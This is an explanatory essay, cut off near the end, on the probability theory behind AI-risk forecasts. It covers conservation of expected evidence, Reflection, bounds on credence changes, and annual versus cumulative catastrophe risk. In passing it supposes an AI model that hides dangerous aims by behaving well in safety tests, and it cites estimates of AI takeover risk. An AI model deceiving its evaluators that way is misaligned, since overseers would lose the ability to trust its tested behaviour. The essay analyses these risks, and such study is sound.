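# Rising AI risk and changing credence: what conservation of expected evidence does and does not forbid

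## Two claims that are easily confused

People who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often estimate the chance of a catastrophe, by which they usually mean human extinction or something about as bad, such as humanity permanently losing control of its future. Someone might predict that "AI risk will be higher in 2030 than it is today" or that "in 2030 I will be more confident that AI causes a catastrophe." These claims sound alike, and people confuse them in conversation. The first compares what might happen during 2030 with what might happen this year, while the second compares the speaker's own opinion now and in 2030 on a question that stays the same. A person can consistently expect the danger to grow every year for a decade and also expect, on average, no change in their confidence that a catastrophe will happen.

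### The objection and the short answer

Many people find that combination suspicious, and they have a serious argument. Suppose Ana says in 2026 that AI worries her a little and will worry her far more in 2030, because the systems of 2030 will be more capable and will work with less supervision. A critic replies that Ana already fully expects those systems. If more capable systems would justify more worry, she already has the justification and should be that worried now. If they would not, she is predicting her own mistake and should resolve not to make it. Either way, the critic says, she cannot justify the gap between her worry now and her worry in 2030. The same objection would apply to a man who said he trusted his business partner completely but was certain to have good reason by next week to think him a thief.

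Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection that makes this argument precise. As Pruss (2012) puts it in *Van Fraassen's Reflection Principle*, if you are rational and see that you will give a claim a certain probability later, you already give it that probability now. People usually don't know exactly what they will think later. Briggs (2009) explains in *Distorted Reflection* that, in that case, the present degree of belief of someone who obeys Reflection equals the average of the degrees of belief they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. A betting argument also supports the principle. Under certain assumptions, a bookmaker can offer anyone who violates Reflection a series of bets that are each acceptable to that person at the time but together lose money however things turn out.

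*Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gave its name to a closely related rule that is better known in writing about AI risk. Before you look at a piece of evidence, the average of the probabilities you might end up with must equal the probability you have now.

Conservation of expected evidence is correct, but it doesn't apply to the claim that AI risk will be higher in 2030. Under the rule, nobody can legitimately expect to raise, on average, their "confidence in a fixed proposition", as Yudkowsky puts it. A fixed proposition is a claim whose content stays the same whenever someone considers it, such as "An AI catastrophe happens by the end of 2050". But "the risk this year" refers to a different year's risk depending on when the phrase is used. A catastrophe in 2026 and a catastrophe in 2030 are different events, and no law of probability makes them equally likely.

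Suppose, for illustration, that Ana puts the risk at 0.1% for 2026 and, if nothing has happened before then, at 1% for 2030. She holds both figures today, and the 2030 figure already reflects what she knows about what 2030 will probably be like. It would be odd to apply that 1% to 2026, when the systems she is worried about don't exist yet.

The critic would be right if Ana gave 5% to a catastrophe by the end of 2050 and also expected that in 2030 she would, on average, give that same claim 20%. Those numbers would conflict, and she would have to change at least one of them. That view is easy to confuse with Ana's actual view, partly because people become more worried both when they change their minds about whether something will happen and when something they always thought likely gets close.

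Reflection has exceptions. Briggs retells the philosopher David Christensen's example of a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone about to take LSQ knows what they will soon believe, but shouldn't believe it now. Briggs therefore demands Reflection only of people who are certain that they will respond properly to true evidence. Ana doesn't need this exception, because she can think that her judgment in 2030 will be excellent and still forecast a higher annual risk. Someone who used the exception to defend a forecast of rising AI risk, by saying that they will be panicking in 2030, would be defending it poorly, since they would be admitting that their later worry is unreasonable.

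### Credences, averages and yearly risks

A wedding can illustrate most of the terms needed here. A couple plan to marry outdoors in Leeds on Saturday 12 June 2027. "It rains in Leeds on 12 June 2027" is a *proposition*, a claim that is either true or false, and it always refers to the same day. "It rains tomorrow" refers to Friday when said on Thursday and to Saturday when said on Friday. The couple can therefore consistently think on Thursday that rain tomorrow is unlikely and on Friday that it is likely. Similarly, "the risk this year" refers to a different year each year.

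A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who is 80% confident of a possibility and so has a credence of 0.8 in it. Suppose the couple's credence in rain on the day is 0.3.

*Evidence* is anything the couple learns that bears on the question, such as the forecast that comes out on the Thursday before. *Updating* means changing a credence in response to evidence. If the forecast is wet, their credence will rise from 0.3 to 0.6, and if the forecast is dry, it will fall to 0.1.

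*Expectation* is used here in its technical sense of a weighted average, the sum of each possible value multiplied by its probability. If an ice-cream seller takes £400 on a dry day and £100 on a wet one, and the chance of rain is 30%, the expected takings are 0.7 × 400 + 0.3 × 100 = £310, even though no day will bring in £310. Credences can be averaged in the same way. Suppose the couple think there is a 40% chance that Thursday's forecast will be wet, and their credence would be 0.6 after a wet forecast and 0.1 after a dry one. Their expected credence after seeing the forecast is then 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3, the same as their current credence. This equality is an instance of conservation of expected evidence, which can be proved in general in a few lines of algebra.

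In the everyday sense, though, the couple do "expect" their credence to change, since they think it 60% likely to fall. The rule allows this because the less likely change is bigger. A drop of 0.2 with probability 0.6 balances a rise of 0.3 with probability 0.4. Much confusion about the rule comes from reading "expected" as "likely".

The remaining terms describe risk over time. *Annual risk*, also called the hazard, is the probability that something happens in a given year if it has not happened already. An old boiler might have a 5% chance of failing for the first time this year. *Cumulative risk* is the probability that it fails at some point within a longer period. At a steady annual risk of 5%, the cumulative risk over ten years is about 40%. It is less than 50% because the 5% applies only in years when the boiler has not already failed. If a boiler gets less reliable with age, its annual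 risk rises from year to year, and the owner can know this on the day of purchase.

### The risk of dying at 40 and at 80

Human mortality is a familiar example of a risk that rises over time. The Social Security Administration's *Death Probabilities* defines the yearly figure as the chance that someone of exactly a given age dies within one year. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives the newest official American figures, which are 0.219% at age 40 (about 1 in 457) and 4.615% at age 80 (about 1 in 22), 21 times as high. The probability rises at every birthday from the eleventh to the ninety-ninth. The pattern is the same for men and women separately. In the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses death rates from 2023, the probability rises from 0.31% at 40 to 5.56% at 80 for men and from 0.16% to 4.12% for women.

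So a 40-year-old can be fairly confident that their yearly risk of death will be many times higher if they reach 80. But adopting the higher figure now would be a bad error. If they applied the 80-year-old's 4.6% to every year from 40 onwards, they would estimate their chance of reaching 80 at 15%, when the death rates of 2024 imply 61%.

We can also use the life table to check what happens to credences in fixed propositions as the yearly risk rises. Suppose Ana is 40 and applies the figures for the whole population to herself. The probabilities below follow from the numbers of survivors and deaths that Arias and colleagues list for each age.

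| Claim | Probability at 40 | Probability at 80, if she is alive |
|---|---|---|
| Ana dies within the coming year | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| Ana dies between her 80th and 81st birthdays | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| Ana dies before her 81st birthday | 41.6% | 4.6% |
| Ana dies eventually | 100% | 100% |

Only the claim that she will die "within the coming year" changes its meaning as she ages, and its probability rises 21-fold over the forty years. Over the same period, her credence that she will die eventually doesn't change, and her credence that she will die before 81 falls by a factor of nine. Rising annual risk is therefore not the same as rising confidence in the outcome.

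The probability that Ana dies between her 80th and 81st birthdays is 2.8% when she is 40 and 4.6% if she reaches 80. The proposition is fixed and she could have predicted this rise at 40, but it is consistent with conservation of expected evidence because the rule averages over all possible futures, and the column for age 80 shows only those in which she survived. At 40, her chance of reaching 80 is 61.2%. In the other 38.8% of cases she dies earlier, and anyone still keeping track puts the probability of her dying at 80 at zero. The average is 0.612 × 4.6% + 0.388 × 0 = 2.8%, her figure at 40. The same calculation works for death before 81, where the cases in which she dies before 80 count as 100% and the average is 41.6%.

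The comparison with AI has limits. These are period tables, which describe a hypothetical group of people who live their whole lives under a single year's death rates. A real person who is 40 today will turn 80 in the 2060s, and medicine will presumably have changed by then, so even the mortality forecast is less certain than its decimal places suggest. The uncertainty about AI is much greater, because demographers can count deaths at every age but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. The annual risk from AI also may not keep rising, since safety methods might improve faster than the systems become dangerous. Still, the same logic applies to both: a foreseeable rise in yearly risk gives no reason to adopt the later figure early.

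People rarely make this mistake about death, because mortality figures are given by age. Most people who follow AI expect systems to keep becoming more capable, so it is natural to forecast rising annual risk. But many public estimates of "p(doom)", an informal term for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe, have no time span. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, points out that the term can mean the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, or shortly after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), and thinks there are about ten other readings. If someone's p(doom) rises from 10% to 20% in two years, they may have changed their mind about a fixed claim, or they may have meant "within ten years" both times, in which case the second estimate covers a period that starts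 and ends two years later.

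## What conservation of expected evidence requires

The rule follows from the way probabilities add up. Take any claim H and any piece of evidence E that will either turn up or fail to. If H is true, it is true either together with E or without it, so the probabilities of those two cases sum to the probability of H:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

The chance that H and E are both true equals the chance of E multiplied by the chance of H if E is true, which mathematicians write as P(H | E). The equation therefore becomes:

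P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

The left side is today's credence in H. Suppose a person responds to evidence by *conditioning*, which means that when they learn E and nothing more, they adopt P(H | E) as their new credence in H. Then the right side is the average of the credences they might hold afterwards, weighted by their probabilities, which completes the proof.

The equation also holds with more than two outcomes. If exactly one of E₁, E₂ and so on up to Eₙ will happen, H splits into n cases, and P(H) is the sum of the n terms P(H | Eᵢ) × P(Eᵢ). This is an instance of the law of total expectation, also called the law of iterated expectations. When evidence keeps arriving, the same equation makes a person's credence a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game is another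 example. Since the equality holds at each step, it holds between any two dates, so today's credence must equal the credence the person expects, on average, to have next month or in 2040.

If finding E would raise a credence, failing to find it must lower that credence, if only slightly. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates violations of this rule with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. Inquisitors treated a bad life as evidence of a woman's guilt, but also a good life, on the grounds that witches take care to seem virtuous. They counted both fear and calm in prison against her. An AI researcher would make the same mistake by treating bad behaviour in a safety test as evidence that a model has dangerous aims, and good behaviour as evidence that it has dangerous aims and is hiding them. If bad behaviour is evidence of danger, good behaviour must be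 evidence of safety, though perhaps very weak evidence, since a dangerous model might also behave well.

### Predictable direction, unpredictable average

An example from the debate about AI risk concerns whether a future model will be "scary smart", by whatever standard the person answering uses. Suppose Ben is 80% sure it will be. If it is, he will put the probability of doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. His probability of doom today should then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

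Ben will probably become more worried. There is an 80% chance that he goes up by 8 percentage points, to 50%, and a 20% chance that he goes down by 32 points, to 10%. Each move multiplied by its probability is 6.4 points, so they cancel. He shouldn't move to 50% now just because he will probably end up there, since that would ignore the 20% chance that the model turns out not to be scary smart. If he were certain that it would be, he should already be at 50%. Ana's critic was right to the extent that people shouldn't wait for evidence they are certain to get before changing their credence.

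The direction of an update can be even more predictable. Suppose a voter goes to bed 99% sure that her candidate has won, and will learn the result for certain in the morning. Her credence has a 99% chance of rising to 100% and a 1% chance of falling to zero, so its expected value is 0.99 × 100% + 0.01 × 0% = 99%, where she started. She still shouldn't move to 100% overnight, because she would then be willing to risk her house to win a penny on a result she hasn't seen.

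The voter expects to move towards what she already thinks is true, as people usually do, because evidence tends to favour the truth. Ben, however, thinks doom is less likely than not, at 42%, yet expects to become more worried about it. The evidence he is waiting for will show whether the dangerous thing has arrived, but not whether it will lead to doom. So a person can reasonably expect to grow more afraid of something they think probably won't happen. But there is a limit to how much more afraid they can expect to become, and it is surprisingly tight for people who start with low estimates.

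### How far a credence can climb

Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 1%, and let *a* be the probability she gives to being at 10% or more in five years. The futures in which she reaches 10% contribute at least *a* × 10% to her average later credence, and the other futures can't contribute less than zero. The average has to be 1%, so *a* is at most one in ten. In general, nobody can consistently think there is more than a 1/x chance that their credence will grow to at least x times its present value. This is Markov's inequality, a standard result about non-negative quantities, and Davis (2013) gives an elementary proof for credences in *Bounding changes in probability over time*.

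Davis also proves the matching limit on falls in credence. Someone who is 99% sure of a catastrophe thinks there is a 1% chance of avoiding one, and the ceiling on the sceptic's credence also applies to that 1%.

| Highest possible chance | Someone at 1% rises to | Someone at 99% falls to |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% or more | 98% or less |
| 20% | 5% or more | 95% or less |
| 10% | 10% or more | 90% or less |
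| 2% | 50% or more | 50% or less |

No such limit applies to the chance that a small credence will halve. Someone at 10% can consistently assign a 60% probability to dropping to 5%, as long as they would otherwise rise to 17.5%. How likely a fall can be depends on how much the credence that the claim is false would grow, and here it would grow only from 90% to 95%.

Markov's inequality limits the chance that the sceptic's credence is 10% or higher on a single date. The same limit applies to the chance that it ever reaches 10%, even if it does so in 2029 and is back at 1% by 2031. Suppose she stops following the subject when her credence first reaches 10%, or at some final date if it never does. A gambler in a fair game can't change her average winnings by choosing in advance a rule for when to quit. In the same way, the sceptic's average credence when she stops is still 1%, so she stops at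 10% or above in at most a tenth of her possible futures. This stronger result is Ville's inequality, from 1939, and *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) proves it in the same way.

The true chance will usually be lower than the ceiling. The sceptic can only have a 10% chance of reaching 10% if her credence would drop to zero in all the other futures, and it is hard to think what could make anyone certain, in five years, that there will be no catastrophe this century. If she is sure her credence will never fall below 0.5%, she can give reaching 10% a chance of at most (1 − 0.5) / (10 − 0.5), or about 5%. Koolen, Pérez-Ortiz and Lardy (2025), in *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds*, cover the more general case where the lower bound falls and the threshold rises over time.

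Sceptics can use this to check their own numbers quickly. Suppose our sceptic says that she would go to 5% if AI systems could run a research laboratory without supervision, and that she thinks it 60% likely that they will do so by 2030. Those futures alone contribute 0.6 × 5% = 3% to her average, three times her stated credence. At least one of the three numbers has to change, but she can't tell which from the arithmetic alone. Perhaps she should be at 3% or higher today, or she may have overstated how much the laboratory would alarm her or how likely she thinks it is. Someone who will take the risk seriously "once mainstream scientists do" can run the same check by estimating how likely that is and what their credence would then be. The check is stricter for lower credences. Anyone who puts the risk at one in a million must be at least 99.99% sure that they will never find themselves at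 1%.

Davis extends the argument to credences that keep going up and down. A rise of 50 percentage points followed by a fall of 50 has a probability of at most one in nine, wherever the person starts. Smaller swings are likelier, but a long run of them is still improbable. A move from 20% to 30% has a probability of at most 2/3 and the move back at most 7/8, so a round trip has at most a 58% chance, and ten in a row less than half a percent. Someone whose p(doom) is 30% on bad days and 20% on good ones, month after month, is very unlikely to be receiving evidence that justifies each change. More likely, different arguments come to mind on different days, in which case neither figure reflects everything they know.

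### Whether to trust a later self

The equation at the start of this section is only about one person's credences at one time. P(H | E) is Ben's credence today in doom, on the assumption that the model is scary smart. His actual credence when he meets the model may differ, since he may panic, forget things or get drunk. Van Fraassen's Reflection principle, from "Belief and the Will" (1984), relates current credences to later ones. In the notation of *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, it requires that P(H | Pnew(H) = r) = r, so on the assumption that your later credence in H, Pnew(H), will be r, your credence now should also be r.

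The betting argument for the principle is easier to follow with numbers. Change the example so that Ben, who hasn't thought very hard, gives doom only a 20% chance if the model is scary smart and 10% if it isn't. That makes 18% overall. But he will in fact be so shaken by a scary-smart model that he jumps to 50%, and a bookmaker knows this. The bookmaker deals in tickets that pay £100 in the event of doom, and Ben will buy or sell one at whatever price his credence makes fair. (Nobody could spend the winnings, of course, but it will turn out that nobody has to collect them.)

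Today the bookmaker buys a ticket from Ben for £20, and they agree to cancel the sale if the model disappoints. They also make a side bet in which the bookmaker pays Ben £6 if the model is scary smart, and Ben pays the bookmaker £24 if it isn't. Ben thinks this is fair because 0.8 × £6 equals 0.2 × £24. If the model is scary smart, Ben then values the ticket at £50 and buys it back at that price. He loses £30 on the ticket and wins £6 on the side bet, for a net loss of £24. If the model disappoints, the ticket sale is cancelled and he loses £24 on the side bet. He loses £24 either way, even though he accepted every bet willingly.

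The bets against Ben are weaker evidence of a fault in him than they seem, because a bookmaker could win money in much the same way from people who are doing nothing wrong. Someone who expects to take LSQ, the drug that makes people sure they can fly, is open to the same kind of bets if they sensibly decline to believe today that they can fly. Memory causes similar problems. In an example that Briggs takes from the philosopher William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti, and you know that you will eventually forget this dinner and remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten. Your later credence that you ate spaghetti tonight will be 10%, but it would be absurd to adopt that credence while you are eating it. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* reports that most philosophers find the unqualified principle implausible because of cases like these.

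According to Briggs, the bets can expose either incoherence or self-doubt. A person who fails to condition is incoherent and loses money on the bets in every possible situation consistent with the evidence. A person who merely *suspects* that they will fail to condition has self-doubt, which may be reasonable. They are sure to lose only in situations where their own beliefs would lead them to accept the bets. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* objects that Briggs's test sets the standard for coherence too high and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. Van Fraassen (1995) avoided the issue by defending Reflection without a betting argument, in a version that also covers vague opinions, the kind most people have about AI.

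The dispute about the bets matters little here, because conservation of expected evidence is a theorem about probabilities and does not depend on betting arguments. The open question is when a person's later opinion deserves the deference that Reflection demands. Briggs asks only people who are certain that they will respond properly to true evidence to obey Reflection. For them, it follows from the axioms of probability and a few idealising assumptions, such as that people know their own credences. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, likewise treats van Fraassen's principle as one about learning, or about favourable changes of opinion more generally, which excludes the effects of taking LSQ.

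Hardly anyone can be certain of their own future good judgment, so Briggs also supplies a correction, which is to subtract the amount by which you expect your later credence to overshoot what the evidence will support. In an example from Patrick Maher, your friend Persi, a magician, is going to tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% sure that he will know, but he is so persuasive that you will believe him completely whether or not he does. If he says heads, the chance that he is right is 95%, which is the 90% chance that he knows plus half of the remaining 10% for lucky guesses. Your credence will be 100%, so you can expect to overshoot by 5 points. On the assumption that Persi will convince you of heads, your credence in heads today should be 95%.

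For someone with a fear of flying, the correction removes nearly all of the later credence. At the gate she knows that her plane is extremely unlikely to crash. She also knows that when it starts to shake, she will feel that she has a one-in-ten chance of dying. Her credence in a crash when she boards shouldn't be 10%, or even 1%, because she expects that kind of shaking on a safe flight and her fear is not evidence about the aircraft. If she expected her errors in each direction to cancel on average, she could still use Reflection, as Briggs notes, but her phobia only makes her overestimate the risk.

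Whether Ben is like the nervous flyer depends on why he would jump to 50%. If he would be panicking, he can keep his 18%. If he would have finally grasped what such a system could do, then his 18% is a mistake and he should be at 42% today. Ben has to judge for himself which is the case. In most matters, the later person's view should be trusted by default because they know more, and someone who has spent a week with the model knows things about it that Ben can only guess at. The flyer is unusual because she can say beforehand what her bias is, which way it goes, and that she will learn almost nothing from turbulence.

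Ben should apply the same standard to reassurance. People get used to machines quickly, so if he is calm in 2030, it may be because nothing alarming has turned up or because he has stopped noticing. If he plans to dismiss any future fear as panic but trust any future calm, his estimate will be too low. Trusting only his future fear would make it too high.

### Conditions for applying the rule

The rule can be used to criticise what someone expects to think later only if the proposition is fixed. "A catastrophe this year" does not qualify, because "this year" refers to different years at different times.

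The theorem also applies only if the person changes their mind by conditioning on true evidence. Changes caused by drugs, forgetting or phobias don't meet this condition. Neither do changes that come from noticing a new implication of existing beliefs, because the theorem assumes someone who has already worked out everything that follows from what they believe, which no human has done. Ben might read nothing new for a month, notice a flaw in his own reasoning and go from 42% to 25%. He hasn't learned any E, so he can't use the rule to judge whether the change was a good one. The rule does imply that if he can already see the flaw, he should correct for it now rather than wait a month.

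Finally, the average has to include every possible future. People usually forget the dull ones, such as those in which a model disappoints, a research programme stalls, or nobody learns much that year. If Ben left out the future in which the model disappoints, his 42% would become 50%. The average must also include futures in which a catastrophe leaves nobody to hold an opinion, with the claim that a catastrophe happens counted as true. Without those futures, a perfectly calibrated person can appear to break the rule, as Ana would if she considered only the futures in which she reaches 80.

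## Turning annual risk into cumulative risk and back

To avoid a catastrophe for ten years, the world has to avoid one in the first year, then in the second, and so on to the tenth. The probability of getting through the whole span is therefore the product of the yearly chances of escape. If r₁ is the annual risk in the first year, r₂ the annual risk in the second, and so on up to rₙ:

Survival = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

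Cumulative risk = 1 − survival

The formula holds even if the years aren't independent, because each annual risk is conditional on no catastrophe having occurred in earlier years. The later figures should therefore reflect whatever people would learn from surviving those years.

If the annual risk stays at r throughout, survival is (1 − r)ⁿ. At 1% a year, the results are as follows.

| Span | Yearly figures added up | Cumulative risk |
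|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 9.6% |
| 50 years | 50% | 39.5% |
| 100 years | 100% | 63.4% |
| 200 years | 200% | 86.6% |

As with the old boiler, adding the annual risks overstates the cumulative risk, and the error grows with the span. The chance of reaching the hundredth year without a catastrophe is 37%, so that year's 1% risk adds only 0.37 percentage points to the total. For events that can happen repeatedly, unlike human extinction, the sum gives the average number of events. A street with a 1% chance of flooding each year will average one flood per century, although 37% of centuries will have none. Adding is nearly accurate when the annual risks are small and the span is short. Ten years at 0.1% a year add up to 1%, and the true cumulative risk is just under that.

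To go in the other direction, take the survival probability over n years and find the steady annual risk that would produce it:

Constant annual equivalent = 1 − survival^(1/n)

A 50% risk over 50 years is equivalent to a constant risk of about 1.4% a year. Dividing 50% by 50 gives 1%, which is too low for the same reason that adding annual risks overstates the cumulative risk. Both methods ignore that each year's risk applies only if the event hasn't already happened.

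### A schedule of rising risk

Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster, Clara, puts the annual risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% for 2027, 2% for 2028, 3% for 2029, 4% for 2030 and 5% for 2031, with no risk afterwards. Assuming no risk after 2031 is unrealistic, but it simplifies the arithmetic and roughly fits the view that people will have either solved the problem or lost control by 2032.

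| Year | Annual risk | Chance of reaching the year | Chance that the catastrophe happens in that year | Cumulative risk by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1% | 100% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2028 | 2% | 99.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 2029 | 3% | 97.0% | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| 2030 | 4% | 94.1% | 3.8% | 9.7% |
| 2031 | 5% | 90.3% | 4.5% | 14.2% |

The cumulative risk is 14.2%, slightly less than the 15% you get by adding the annual risks. A constant risk of 3% a year over the same five years gives almost exactly the same total. Clara's schedule in reverse, starting at 5% and falling to 1%, also gives 14.2%, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. A schedule with a 14.2% risk in 2029 and none in the other years gives the same total again. Forecasters with these four schedules would all answer "How likely is an AI catastrophe by the end of 2031?" with about 14%, though they disagree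 about the risk in nearly every year.

A single annual figure is a poor guide to the total. If Clara's listeners hear only her 1% for 2027 and assume it will stay constant, they will estimate her five-year risk at 4.9%, about a third of what she believes. If they hear only her 5% for 2031 and apply it to all five years, they will get 22.6%.

### State risks and step risks

Whether an annual risk figure is informative depends on where the risk comes from. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk comes from being in a certain situation and accumulates for as long as the situation lasts. For example, if nobody deflects asteroids, a large one is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because it has an extra year to do so. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation,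 and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. EA Forum suggests AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Suppose a patient has a 2% chance of dying in surgery. Postponing her operation from November to January lowers this year's risk of dying in surgery from 2% to zero and raises next year's from zero to 2%, but it doesn't change how dangerous the operation is.

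Annual figures for AI work the same way if the danger lies in one transition. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) splits the risk from superintelligence this century into two factors: the chance that someone builds it this century and the chance of a catastrophe afterwards. Clara's schedule could come from such a view. Suppose she is certain that the transition will happen by the end of 2031 and gives it a 14.2% chance of ending in immediate catastrophe, whenever it happens. If she thinks the chance that it happens is 7% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 21% in 2029, 27% in 2030 and 32% in 2031, her annual risks will be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5%.

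On this reading, Clara's annual risk rises from 1% to 5% only because she thinks a late transition is likelier than an early one, not because she thinks AI systems will become more dangerous. Her 5% for 2031 is an average over two situations. If the world reaches 2031, there is a 65% chance that the transition has already gone well, which leaves no risk, and a 35% chance that it is still to come, which leaves a risk of 14.2%. If she decided that the whole transition would come ten years later, her annual risks for 2027 to 2031 would drop to zero, but her cumulative risk by the end of 2041 would still be 14.2%.

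AI may not fit neatly into either category. A system that can help anyone design a pathogen is dangerous for as long as people have access to it, so that part of the danger is a state risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to the philosopher David Thorstad discussed below, treats superintelligence mainly as a transition risk, but accepts that some danger might persist after a successful transition unless a benign system gained a permanent advantage over all its competitors. Developers may also make a risky transition with each new generation of systems, and a long series of these can look much like a state risk in the yearly figures.

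In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff looked for historical comparisons that might suggest a starting estimate of the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction. Some comparisons give a yearly rate and others a chance per event, so Freitas-Groff sorted the estimates into risk over 10 years, risk over 50 years and risk per event. The table shows the weighted averages for three of the comparisons and the overall averages, which also include other comparisons.

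| Comparison | 10-year risk | 50-year risk | Risk per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known threats of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.12% |
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | 1.6% | 6.7% | 8.9% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Overall average | 1.04% | 3.75% | 4.98% |

The known threats behave like a state risk, because five times as long an exposure brings five times the risk. Freitas-Groff treats product defects as a pure step risk, with the same chance of a serious defect over ten years, fifty years or the product's whole life. The risk from the more intelligent species falls in between. Its 10-year risk is 1.6%, which would grow to about 8% over 50 years at a constant annual rate. Freitas-Groff's 50-year figure is 6.7%, so the annual risk must fall after the first decade.

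Freitas-Groff describes this exercise as rough, and the overall averages depend on subjective weights. They still show why risk figures should be compared with care, since someone who quotes 1% and someone who quotes 5% may have read the same document and picked different columns. Freitas-Groff keeps all three columns because people sometimes find it easier to think in yearly terms, because what ultimately matters is whether a preventable catastrophe ever happens, and because nearer risks may still matter more, since people may be better able to prevent the more distant ones.

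### Faster progress can raise annual risk and lower the total

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) presents an economic model in which faster technological progress can make a catastrophe less likely, even if AI risk is rising every year because the technology is advancing. In the simplest version, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, and civilisation has to pass through every level in turn. Faster progress brings the dangerous levels forward, which can raise the risk in the next few years, but it also shortens the time spent at each of them. Provided that the danger eventually fades, a catastrophe becomes less likely overall.

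Suppose Clara's five annual risks belong to five stages of technology, each lasting a year, and the danger ends after the fifth. If developers move through the stages twice as fast, the effect on the total risk depends on how the faster pace changes the risk of each stage.

| Scenario | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pace | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% | 14.2% |
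| Double pace, risk depends on time spent in each stage | 1.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 0 | 0 | 7.4% |
| Double pace, each stage has a fixed risk | 3.0% | 6.9% | 5.0% | 0 | 0 | 14.2% |
| Double pace, haste roughly doubles the risk of each stage | 5.9% | 13.3% | 9.8% | 0 | 0 | 26.3% |

Annual risk is higher in 2027 and 2028 in all three faster scenarios, but cumulative risk can halve, stay the same or nearly double. People who saw only that the annual risk for 2027 had risen from 1% to 1.5% might reasonably be alarmed, although in that scenario the change of pace has made them much safer.

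Trammell and Aschenbrenner express the same three possibilities with an exponent on the speed of progress. If the hazard is proportional to speed raised to a power below 1, faster progress lowers the total risk. If the power is 1, speed doesn't affect the total risk, and if it is above 1, faster progress raises the total. The double-pace scenarios in the table use powers of 0, 1 and 2. A power of 1 corresponds to the economist Chad Jones's "Russian roulette" model, in which each new technology is a pull of the trigger and pulling faster doesn't change the odds of any one pull.

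Stopping altogether has different effects from slowing down. If the danger comes from states, a permanent halt freezes the hazard at its present level, and even a small constant risk makes catastrophe practically certain eventually, but if the danger comes from steps, a halt removes the remaining risk. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of the model's first draft, raises a version of this objection, that if growth stopped for a thousand years, the hazard should fall almost to zero because nobody would invent new dangerous technologies.

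Trammell and Aschenbrenner's newest version allows for both. In a passage quoted by the business newsletter 2PM (*Strategy*, 2026), they write that a halt can lower transition risk, but that the growth rate that minimises total risk is above zero as long as there is any state risk. They add in the abstract (2025) that this rate "may easily be high". 2PM concludes that slowing technological progress usually makes civilisational failure more likely. The model doesn't support that conclusion when the danger comes from the transitions themselves.

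Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the danger can fade because people spend more on safety as they get richer, since extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. If this effect is strong enough, the hazard rises for a while and then falls towards zero. They call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer. In their illustrative simulation, the hazard today is 0.1% a year and the chance of long-term survival is 65%. A sudden leap equivalent to ten years of technological progress immediately raises the hazard to 0.12% a year, but it also raises the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

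That gain is small and depends on assumptions that fit AI poorly. The leap has to advance all technologies together, including the ones that make people safer. If companies speed up AI but safety research and legislation don't speed up too, the result can reverse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast technology advances. In that case, civilisation has some chance of surviving forever if technology grows slightly slower than linearly, but catastrophe is certain if it grows slightly faster than linearly. They also assume that governments choose the best possible safety policy for their citizens, and note that other researchers think actual policy falls far short.

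So the model is good evidence that annual and cumulative risk can move in opposite directions, but much weaker evidence that racing ahead with AI would be safe. Whether it would be safe to race depends largely on how dangerous it is to wait. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Bostrom considers the state risks of the period before advanced AI low compared with the step risk from AI itself. On that view, there is little to gain from hurrying, and delaying to make the transition safer is probably worthwhile.

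### What a reduction in risk is worth

Confusing annual risk with cumulative risk can also distort estimates of the value of reducing a risk. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticises a well-known calculation by Bostrom in which even a tiny reduction in extinction risk looks enormously valuable. If Earth could support 10¹⁶ more human lives over the next billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would save 100 million lives in expectation.

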